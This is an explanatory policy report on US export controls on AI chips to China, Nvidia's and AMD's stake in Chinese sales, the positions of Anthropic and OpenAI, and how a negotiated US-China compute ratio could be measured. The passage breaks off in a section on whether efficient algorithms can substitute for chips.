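# How the US AI industry divides over chip sales to China, and what that means for a negotiated compute ratio

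## What are the chip controls, and what would a compute ratio be?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, on the reasoning that whoever has more computing power can build stronger AI. American companies disagree about the policy. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, has fought the controls. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and rents computing power in bulk, has campaigned for them. Other AI developers and cloud companies hold positions in between or have changed their positions. This disagreement would matter a lot if the US and China ever tried to negotiate how much AI computing power each may hold. Such an agreement would need to set a compute ratio, the proportion between the American total and the Chinese one, and companies that already disagree about chip sales would have to take a position on it.

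### What the chips do, and whose hands they pass through

An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up most of an AI model's computation. Developers need these chips to train a model, by adjusting its billions of internal values against data, and to run the finished model each time a customer uses it. "Compute" is the industry's word for the capacity to do both.

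Labs can run short of chips both for training models and for serving customers. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took roughly 25,000 chips, and it cites experts who expect a single leading model to need millions by 2030. A lab without spare chips to serve customers has to turn them away, charge them more or give them a weaker model. The largest labs have avoided the worst shortages by taking a growing share of the world's chips. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once a few labs use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as total chip production does.

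The supply chain begins with toolmakers such as ASML in the Netherlands and Applied Materials in California, which build the machines that print and etch circuits onto silicon. Chip factories buy those machines, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips inside American data centres, as Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes. Nvidia designs and sells chips but owns no factory, so it pays TSMC to make them. Its chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute. Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centres, supply much of the rest.

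Most of the chips then go to cloud companies, which rent them out or use them in-house. OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. These two labs have the most to say about compute but own very little of it. Google is involved at nearly every stage: it designs chips, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, rents some of it to Anthropic, and runs a rival lab, Google DeepMind.

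Because the chip supply chain has so few links, a government can restrict it at specific points. American and allied limits on toolmakers' sales to China hold back the country's own chip production. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, argues that this is why Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot make them at scale. Limits on chipmakers' sales to China cut off the imports that would make up the shortfall.

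### How an export licence works

The US chip controls, often called a "chip ban", are legally a licence requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of controlled goods. A company that wants to send a listed item to a restricted destination must first apply for a licence, naming the buyer and the intended use, and officials from several departments review the application.

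Whether an AI chip is on the list depends largely on its total processing performance, or TPP, which is the trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. The main threshold is 4,800, and Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2023, scores about 15,800. US law also applies to TSMC-made chips that never enter the United States, because TSMC uses American technology.

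Licence reviewers refuse nearly every application under a "presumption of denial", which makes the licence requirement work as a ban, but they may approve applications under "case-by-case review". An administration can therefore open or shut the Chinese market for a chip by changing the reviewers' instructions, while the chip stays on the list.

### The rules since October 2022

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. It stopped sales of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS restricted those too, by dropping the connection test and relying on TPP and TPP per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of only about 2,400 but fast memory, so it is much better at running a finished model than at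 training a new one.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for another year and a half, until BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

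Policy on the H20 changed even faster. The administration halted sales in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. New licensing terms formalized that decision in January 2026. They required the chips to pass through the United States so that the government could collect 25% on each sale, and they limited the volume shipped to China based on US sales. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) judged that these terms, arriving as Congress moved to restrict remote access to chips, sent mixed signals about Washington's goals.

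Few H200s reached China, at least at first, largely because Beijing ran its own licensing system. In July 2026 the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In August China let in some of the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had ordered, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips apiece, reportedly had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep depending on Nvidia (cited in Technopolis News, 2026, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*).

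Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026. But on November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

The newest rule took effect two days later and restricts rented compute. Until then, a Chinese company could generally make lawful use of chips in Malaysia that it could not lawfully import. BIS now requires a licence for chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. That equals about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil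 and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the US. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, with writing the rule.

All of this is executive action, which a president can reverse. Members of Congress are pushing at least four bills that would write chip restrictions into law, as The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported in November.

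### How much compute each country has

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chips through customs records, company accounts and analysts' reports. In its latest estimate, published in *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American lead is widening, with 78% of new compute going to the US in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

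That estimate counts chips by location, so a data centre in Malaysia that works for a Chinese company adds nothing to China's 10%. Customs records are also least reliable for smuggled goods. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling.

China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned more than 70%. This figure leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese firms rent abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" were smuggled through 2025, with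 a median of 660,000. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3.) The world total was then about 20 million, so the median would raise the Chinese share from 5% to roughly 8%.

There is no good public figure for how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. American law generally permitted such rentals until November. After a scandal forced out Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that month, Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more Nvidia capacity abroad before the rules tightened, The Korea Times reported.

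### What a ratio would fix, and what it would leave open

A compute ratio is an agreed proportion between the amounts of compute the United States and China may each hold. Parity is a ratio of one to one. Negotiators would have to decide what to count, and the present ratio varies severalfold depending on that choice.

| What is counted | US to China | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that ended up in each country since 2022 | about 7 to 1 | Epoch AI |
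| Compute owned at the end of 2025 (five US companies against all Chinese companies) | about 14 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| The same, with the median estimate of smuggled chips added for China | about 9 to 1 | Epoch AI |
| Compute added during 2026, as forecast in 2025, with no chip exports to China | 31 to 1 | IFP |
| The same, with sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip | under 4 to 1 | IFP |

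The first three ratios come from dividing the shares above. The ownership rows understate the American side because they omit every US owner outside the top five. Even so, if the two governments agreed on a ratio of ten to one, the United States would be over its allowance if compute were counted by ownership, while China would be over if it were counted by location.

A compute ratio also depends on whether it counts chips or computing power. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, 何 reported, because so many of its chips are weaker models. Counting chips in a treaty would make China look nearly twice as strong as counting computing power would. It would also reward whichever side replaced old chips with fast ones.

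Rented compute is harder to count, because a chip can be located in one country, owned by a company in another and used by a customer in a third. The H200s that ByteDance and Tencent must keep outside the mainland would count toward China's total if the ratio were based on ownership or use, but not if it were based on location. The November rule uses the location of the customer's headquarters. This is the strictest approach for China and probably the hardest to verify, since an inspector can count the machines in a building more easily than find out who is using them.

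A ratio can also apply to the chips each side already has or to the chips it adds each year. The choice matters because both sides could add chips quickly. Suppose the United States starts with 14 million H100-equivalents and China with 1 million, close to the ownership figures for the end of 2025, and the two agree on parity in new chips only. If each adds 10 million in the first year, the overall ratio drops from 14 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If each side's additions grow at that rate, to 25 million in the second year, the ratio falls below 1.4 to 1. An American negotiator who accepted parity in new chips to protect the existing lead would therefore lose most of it within about two years.

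A compute ratio doesn't set the total amount of compute. Seven to one could mean 14 million H100-equivalents against 2 million, or 140 million against 20 million. The two countries could therefore reach parity through sales or through cuts. With sales, China would buy or build more chips until it caught up. On the ownership figures, it would need some 13 million more H100-equivalents, most of which only Nvidia and a few other American designers could supply. This would be the biggest export order in the history of the chip industry. With cuts, American companies would come down to China's level, giving up about thirteen-fourteenths of what the five largest now own. That would shut down much of the American AI business. A negotiated deal might combine sales and cuts.

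Only a ceiling on total compute would stop both sides from growing together. A domestic cap would be a ceiling that American law imposed on American companies, limiting how much compute they may own or use, or how large a single training run may be. Congress could pass a domestic cap without any agreement with China, and a treaty could set a compute ratio even if the US had no such cap.

As of early December 2026, no government is known to have proposed a compute ratio. The closest proposals are treaty drafts by researchers, which set ceilings on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, written by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil in 2023, proposes a worldwide ban on developing any AI system that takes more than an agreed amount of compute. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian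 nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the size of training runs and track chips to check compliance. Both drafts limit how much compute may go into one model, not how much a country may own. The United States could therefore keep seven or fourteen times as many chips as China, provided that no one put too much compute into a single model.

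## Why do chipmakers want to sell to China?

If China reached compute parity by buying chips, most of the money would go to Nvidia. For now, Nvidia's Chinese business is shrinking. Customers from China supplied about a fifth of its revenue until early 2025, but in the latest quarter the licensed AI chips under debate in Washington brought in only 2%. Nvidia has kept fighting for this market because it could become very large again. The company also argues that selling to China is good for the United States. That claim should be judged separately from Nvidia's financial interest, since a policy that benefits the company could still be right.

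### How much China is worth

The table uses figures from Nvidia's annual report, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. Nvidia counts a customer as Chinese if its headquarters are in mainland China or Hong Kong.

| Fiscal year (ends in late January) | Revenue from Chinese customers | Total revenue | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
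| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

The early controls did little harm to this business, because Nvidia replaced each banned chip with a weaker one and Chinese companies bought it. When Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, China and the other restricted destinations had accounted for about a quarter of Nvidia's data centre revenue. Fortune (2023) reported that the company expected its sales there to "decline significantly" the next quarter. But over the following fiscal year, with the H20 on sale, revenue from Chinese customers doubled.

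The April 2025 halt on H20 sales did more damage. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts orders it could not use, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, a chapter of its annual report. That was less than two weeks of the year's operating profit. Getting permission to sell again didn't help much. Fortune (2025) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August 2025 that the company might sell as much as $5 billion of H20s in a single quarter if geopolitical tensions eased. By the time of the annual report, six months later, it had sold about $60 million under the new licences.

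The US government wanted a share of this money. President Trump confirmed in August 2025 that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China, according to Daily Sabah's *AI bellwether Nvidia still rides strong but shares retreat*. That comes to $9 million on revenue of $60 million. The 25% charge on the H200 could have raised up to $600 million on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in the latest quarter.

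Licensed sales are only part of what Nvidia earns from Chinese customers. The annual totals probably also include gaming processors and chips that Chinese companies installed in data centres abroad. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres threatens those installations, so it could cost Nvidia more than losing its licensed sales would.

Those sales had only just begun to grow when they stopped. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). In the next quarter, which ended on October 25, the $2.4 billion in licensed sales made up 2.2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data centre revenue. For the current quarter, Nvidia forecasts total revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, and assumes no data centre compute revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia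 Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That 3% margin is $3.9 billion, which is more than the previous quarter's licensed sales.

News reports have sometimes muddled these numbers. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it had made $2.4 billion there from "less-advanced" chips. Those were licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and they are less advanced only compared with the newer Blackwell line. Nvidia has stopped shipping them, so the $2.4 billion does not show a separate, continuing trade in weaker chips. The forecast of no revenue covers only data centre compute, so Nvidia may still expect to sell gaming processors and other products in China.

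Nvidia's interest in China makes more sense given how much it could sell there. If China accounted for a fifth of the latest quarter's revenue, that would be $23 billion, almost ten times what Nvidia sold there under licence. Selling to China would also make Nvidia less dependent on a few American customers. The largest cloud companies supplied $60.1 billion of last quarter's data centre revenue, and some of them, including Google and Amazon, design their own chips and could buy fewer from Nvidia.

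AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, has a similar interest on a smaller scale. It earned about 24% of its 2024 revenue in China, though much of that came from ordinary computer processors. The April 2025 licence requirement also covered AMD's MI308 chip, and the company took about $800 million in charges. It later agreed to the same 15% payment.

### Keeping developers on American technology

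Huang's broadest argument is that the world should build its AI on American technology. Programmers write for Nvidia's chips through CUDA, its software platform, and moving a large project to another company's chips takes time and money. Chinese labs publish many models that anyone can download and run. Models that those labs develop on Nvidia chips will run well on Nvidia chips everywhere, but if the labs switch to Huawei, a phone company in Kenya may find that the Chinese model it downloaded runs best on Huawei's chips, and buy those instead.

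Nvidia similarly warns investors in its annual report that demand for its products could fall if developers run open-source AI models on competitors' platforms. It has since agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. The industry analyst Zeus Kerravala thinks the software, systems and supply chain around Nvidia's chips protect the company more than the chips themselves do (Kerravala 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). So Nvidia probably believes this argument. But the annual report describes a danger to Nvidia's sales, which doesn't by itself show a danger to the United States.

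The usual argument for selling chips to China is that Chinese dependence on American chips gives Washington influence. This may be true, but Washington can use that influence only by threatening to cut off the chips, a policy Nvidia opposes.

Beijing also knows that depending on American chips is risky. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November to enter the mainland because Chinese officials had withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so on Epoch AI's ownership estimate, those chips would increase the compute that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by more than half. A government willing to leave that much computing power in storage is unlikely to let its developers become locked into an American platform. Nvidia is probably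 right that many Chinese developers would choose its chips, but Beijing can influence what they buy.

### A protected home market for Huawei

Chip companies improve by selling chips. Revenue pays for the next design, customers find the faults, and factories waste less silicon as they gain experience. An American ban removes Huawei's strongest competitor from the huge Chinese market. Huawei could then use the revenue and experience it gains at home to compete with Nvidia in other countries. Huang has compared this to 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became the leading supplier while the United States had no large manufacturer of its own. Some outside observers agree with at least part of this argument, including the Emarketer analyst Jacob Bourne, who said in August 2025 that the restrictions were "fueling domestic chipmaking in China", as Daily Sabah reported.

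However, a protected market helps Huawei only to the extent that Huawei can supply it. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Its output has probably grown since then, but there are three times that many H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and each is more powerful than Huawei's best chip of 2025. Huawei's output is limited because the factories that make its chips cannot buy the best chipmaking machines. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, removing Nvidia from the market won't immediately lead to more Huawei chips, but it will let Huawei charge more and invest the profits, which could matter a great deal in five years.

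The comparison with 5G is also weakest here, because Huawei built its 5G business while TSMC could still make its chips. The US government cut off that supply in 2020.

Huawei now gets much of its protection from its own government, which is another problem with blaming the American ban. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, AsiaOne reported, and Beijing then restricted the imports. Nvidia could reply that Beijing learned from American controls not to trust American suppliers, and the controls surely strengthened that view. But China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the first controls. Steady sales might have slowed Huawei, but they would not have ended China's effort to replace Nvidia.

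### Paying for research

Kress made the economic case in August 2025: "Every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy." Part of that benefit is supposed to come through research. Nvidia releases new chips every year and funds their development from its sales. In fiscal 2026 it spent about $18.6 billion, or 8.6% of its revenue, on research and development. Its revenue from Chinese customers was slightly higher, at $19.7 billion. At Nvidia's average gross margin of 71%, those customers would have contributed about $14 billion after the cost of the products, enough to pay for three-quarters of the research.

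But Nvidia doesn't need Chinese customers to pay for its research, at least while the boom lasts. Between fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026, its revenue from Chinese customers fell by about a fifth, yet its research spending rose by more than 40% because sales grew so quickly elsewhere. In the latest quarter Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through share buybacks and dividends, nearly twelve times what it took in from licensed sales to China. The argument that Chinese sales fund research might work better for AMD, which is much smaller.

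Selling chips to China may also leave fewer for American buyers when factory space and memory are short. In November 2025 Kress said that cloud capacity had sold out and that even Nvidia's older chips were fully utilized, according to TrendForce. By August 2026 the company was warning of shortages of memory components, according to Global News' *Nvidia data centre revenue more than doubled to $89B* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 along with Nvidia's newer chips, and every H200 needs a lot of fast memory.

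It is hard to say how often this happens. Full utilization shows that customers want computing power, but not that an American company would have bought those particular H200s, which are two generations old. Chips also may not be the tightest constraint. Nvidia warns in its annual report that shortages of data centres, energy and capital could limit its customers' growth. If an American company can't get electricity for a new data centre, it loses nothing when Nvidia sells the chips to someone else.

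The argument that sales to China fund Nvidia's research is strongest when Nvidia has spare chips, because a sale to China then brings in extra revenue and takes nothing from American buyers. But since 2023, Nvidia has mostly had a shortage. When supply is short, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to another customer, so it adds little to the research budget and leaves an American buyer waiting.

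### China will build AI anyway

Chinese companies have money and skilled engineers, and they already train capable models. Chipmakers argue that American controls can't stop them and affect only whose chips China uses, so the United States gives up revenue and influence without gaining any safety.

China will certainly build AI with or without American chips, but how much it can build and run depends partly on its compute. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In 2026, Chinese companies ordered H200s and hurried to rent Nvidia chips abroad, which they would have had little reason to do if they had enough compute at home.

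The national totals also suggest that the controls matter. The American lead kept growing in the first half of 2026, when very few H200s reached China, so China's own chipmakers were not making up the shortfall. IFP forecasts that B30A sales would shrink the American advantage in new compute from 31:1 to under 4:1. IFP supports the controls, and its estimate depends on how many chips Nvidia is assumed to sell. Even if the true effect were half as large, sales would still strongly affect the compute ratio.

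Nvidia's arguments about Huawei and China's progress are also hard to reconcile with its claim that the chips do little harm. If Huawei can soon make enough good chips, the controls will achieve little, but Nvidia will lose most of its Chinese market whatever Washington does. If Huawei can't, Nvidia's chips would add a lot to what China can do, so withholding them has a real effect. Nvidia's case is strongest if Huawei is weak today but would catch up within several years if it had the market to itself. Nobody knows how long catching up would take, but it depends heavily on whether China can get or build better chipmaking machines.

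### What Huang changed in December

Huang used to argue for sales with great confidence. He gave assurances that no one was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). He resigned in mid-November and returned as chief executive later that month. In early December, he gave Congress two written statements, one for a closed House interview and one for a public Senate hearing. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares them.

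| Subject | House, December 1 | Senate, December 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | Restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market, and America must not repeat its 5G mistake | Neither warning appears |
| American technology | The world should build its AI on it | The same |
| Geopolitics | No comparable admission | Huang "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics" |
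| Nvidia's compliance | Huang believes Nvidia has obeyed all export control laws | Nvidia must comply fully, with no assurance about the past |
| Smuggling | Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them | The same, but no company can stop smuggling alone |

Huang dropped his argument about Huawei and kept the closely related one about American technology. The two sound very different to a senator, because a warning about Huawei is a criticism of export controls, while supporters of the controls can also accept praise for American technology.

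Nvidia's interest in China had weakened by then. Beijing was blocking most imports, licensed sales were about 2% of revenue, and a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, had made the trade riskier. But all of this was already true on December 1, when Huang still warned about Huawei. Between the two statements, House members questioned him for almost 12 hours, and several came out angry. Nvidia's business had not changed in those two days, so Huang more likely dropped the warning for tactical reasons than because the company's interest had changed. He may still have meant what he wrote about geopolitics.

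Nvidia began making other changes before December, and these may be more fundamental. On November 17 its chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle. The board had also set up a committee to oversee export compliance. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, thinks this may lead Nvidia to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge (Tao and Chi (2026), in *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel*). Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments by then, but Kress did not explain why. Stopping may have cost the company little, because Beijing was holding back most of the chips.

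A better test would come if Beijing opened its market again. The export bill that Congress was close to passing in early December would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would still let the government license H200 sales, although Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. If China then invited H200 imports and Nvidia turned down legal orders worth billions of dollars, that would be strong evidence that it now saw its interests differently. If Nvidia instead applied for licences the next week, its change of tone in December would look like a response to a month of political setbacks in Washington.

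If Nvidia designs another chip to fall just within the export limits, as it did with the H800 and H20, that would show it still wants as much of the Chinese market as the law allows. And if Huang stops warning about Huawei in the Senate but repeats the warning to a friendlier audience, such as an investor conference, he hasn't really withdrawn it.

Nvidia can now sell nearly everything it makes without China, so it loses little by holding back. That restraint may not face its hardest test until the current boom slows. If American cloud companies cut their orders and chips began to pile up, China would again look like a market worth $20 billion or more a quarter, and Nvidia would have a much stronger reason to ask Washington for permission to sell there.

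## Do the frontier labs agree on keeping chips from China?

The American frontier labs have not united behind export controls, even though all of them compete with Chinese models and none makes most of its money from selling chips. Anthropic has campaigned for the controls since January 2025 and keeps asking for stricter ones. OpenAI backed them, went quiet, and then backed them again. The sources consulted here contain no statement on chip exports by Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so their positions are unclear.

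### Anthropic asks for more each time

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to come close to the best American ones at a small fraction of the cost. Some commentators concluded that the chip controls had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed in an essay, writing that R1 had made the controls "more existentially important than they were a week ago" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*). He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He argued that both countries would have such AI if China could get that many chips. Otherwise, the United States and its allies would have it alone for a while, and they might make a temporary lead last because AI systems can help build better ones.

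Three months later, in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic strongly supported the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and asked for a tighter version. Countries in the rule's middle tier could buy the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, about $40 million worth, without a licence. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) proposes lowering this limit, because smugglers could place many orders just under it. The company also wanted more money for enforcement, and larger allowances for middle-tier countries that secured their data centres and signed agreements with Washington. The Trump administration dropped the rule the next month.

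On December 2, 2025, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, asked a Senate subcommittee to resist sales of the H200. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025) calls access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. After Trump allowed the sales, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said at Davos in January 2026 that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

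Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, calls for the US and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. In July Chhabra put the actual lead at six to nine months, according to Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Later that month Amodei wrote in a post for Anthropic that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." In September the company supported three bills in Congress, according to Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to review chip licences, the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Anthropic quit a large trade association that was lobbying against all three.

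Over these twenty months, Anthropic's reasoning hardly changed, but it expanded what it wanted to keep from China to include rented compute and access to American models.

### OpenAI changes its position twice

OpenAI started in roughly the same place. In March 2025 it told the administration that it supported "strict export controls" on China. Its policy proposals that year centered on spreading "democratic AI", which uses American technology and follows democratic rules, as an alternative to systems that the Chinese Communist Party controls. But in August its chief executive, Sam Altman, doubted that chip bans would do much. The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating China's AI surge* reports him saying that Washington might control the wrong thing, or "maybe people build fabs or find workarounds".

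These statements are compatible, if only barely, since a company can support a policy while doubting that it will be enough. But chipmakers also argue that China will find a way around the controls, and that argument sounds more convincing from a company that doesn't sell chips.

OpenAI's support then faded. A federal framework it proposed in June 2026 had one line on the subject, which called for stronger export controls but didn't mention China. By October, congressional aides and lobbyists were telling Politico that the company had stopped pushing for limits, just as supporters of the chip bills were counting on its help. One aide said that "silence is doing Nvidia's work for it", according to *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026). A lobbyist said OpenAI had gone quiet because it didn't want to challenge the president.

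OpenAI also has financial ties to Nvidia. Nvidia completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI in February 2026. In August it agreed to be the only chip supplier for an Ohio data centre that OpenAI will lease, and to guarantee up to $105 billion for the first phase.

Then OpenAI changed its position again. In mid-November, Bloomberg reported that the company was backing a push in Congress against China's access to AI chips, according to *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026). This came within days of Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia, when opposing Nvidia had become much less risky. Perhaps OpenAI's leaders had also grown more worried about China, but the company had stayed quiet while the risk was higher.

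### A letter that isn't about chips

Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did all sign a public letter on a related subject, open-weight models, in July 2026. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends these models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Kimi K3 prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI that came near the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, and some officials in Washington were considering restrictions on such models. The letter had 235 signatories by August 2, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed a little late, and Anthropic didn't sign.

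The letter takes no position on chip exports, so its list of signatures, which puts Nvidia on one side and Anthropic on the other, doesn't show who opposes chip controls. A company can want Americans to be free to run Kimi K3 and also want to keep Nvidia's chips away from the lab that trained it. Amodei holds something close to this view. He said he agreed with much of the letter and opposed a ban on open-weight models, but he objected to its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

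Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that how a company makes money can help predict its view of open models. Companies that sell chips gain from every additional model, while labs that sell access to closed models lose customers to free ones. That fits Nvidia and Anthropic well but fits Google and OpenAI badly, since both signed despite selling mostly closed models.

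Group memberships offer further but weak evidence of where the labs stand. SpaceX's AI business was a founding member of an alliance that Nvidia launched to promote open models. Google and OpenAI belonged to the trade association that Anthropic left. The association's spokesperson said its members broadly agreed in opposing the three chip bills, but two months later OpenAI was reportedly backing action in Congress, so membership is a poor guide to what a company itself wants.

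### The argument for a democratic lead

Anthropic has set out the case for controls more fully than any other lab, above all in *2028*. It has four premises:

1. **Compute is the bottleneck.** How capable a country's AI can become depends more on its compute than on its talent, data or energy.
2. **China can't make enough.** Its chip industry is years behind, so the US and its allies can hold back Chinese AI by refusing to sell chips and chipmaking machines.
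3. **A lead gives time.** A country that is well ahead can work on safety and set rules, while a close race pushes every lab to release models too early.
4. **Democracies should have that time.** Authoritarian governments would use powerful AI for repression and military dominance.

The conclusion is that the United States should keep chips from China and make its lead as long as it can.

Good evidence supports the first premise, and some of it comes from China. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said that Chinese labs might need up to four times as much computing power as American ones to get equal results. Leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have described limited chip access as their main constraint, according to David Feith's testimony, which the Hudson Institute published in June 2026. Anthropic cites Epoch AI's estimate that, from late 2021 to early 2025, American labs increased the compute in their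 training runs about fivefold a year and Chinese labs about threefold.

For the second premise, Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. So Altman's worry about new Chinese factories doesn't look urgent, though two years of roadmaps can't show what China will be able to build in 2032. But he was right about workarounds. Anthropic itself says Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones for two reasons: they smuggle chips and rent them in Southeast Asia, and they copy American models.

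### How many months a compute lead is worth

The common objection to the first premise is that clever algorithms can replace chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that the controls may even be speeding up China's AI progress, because the shortage of chips makes Chinese engineers find more efficient methods.

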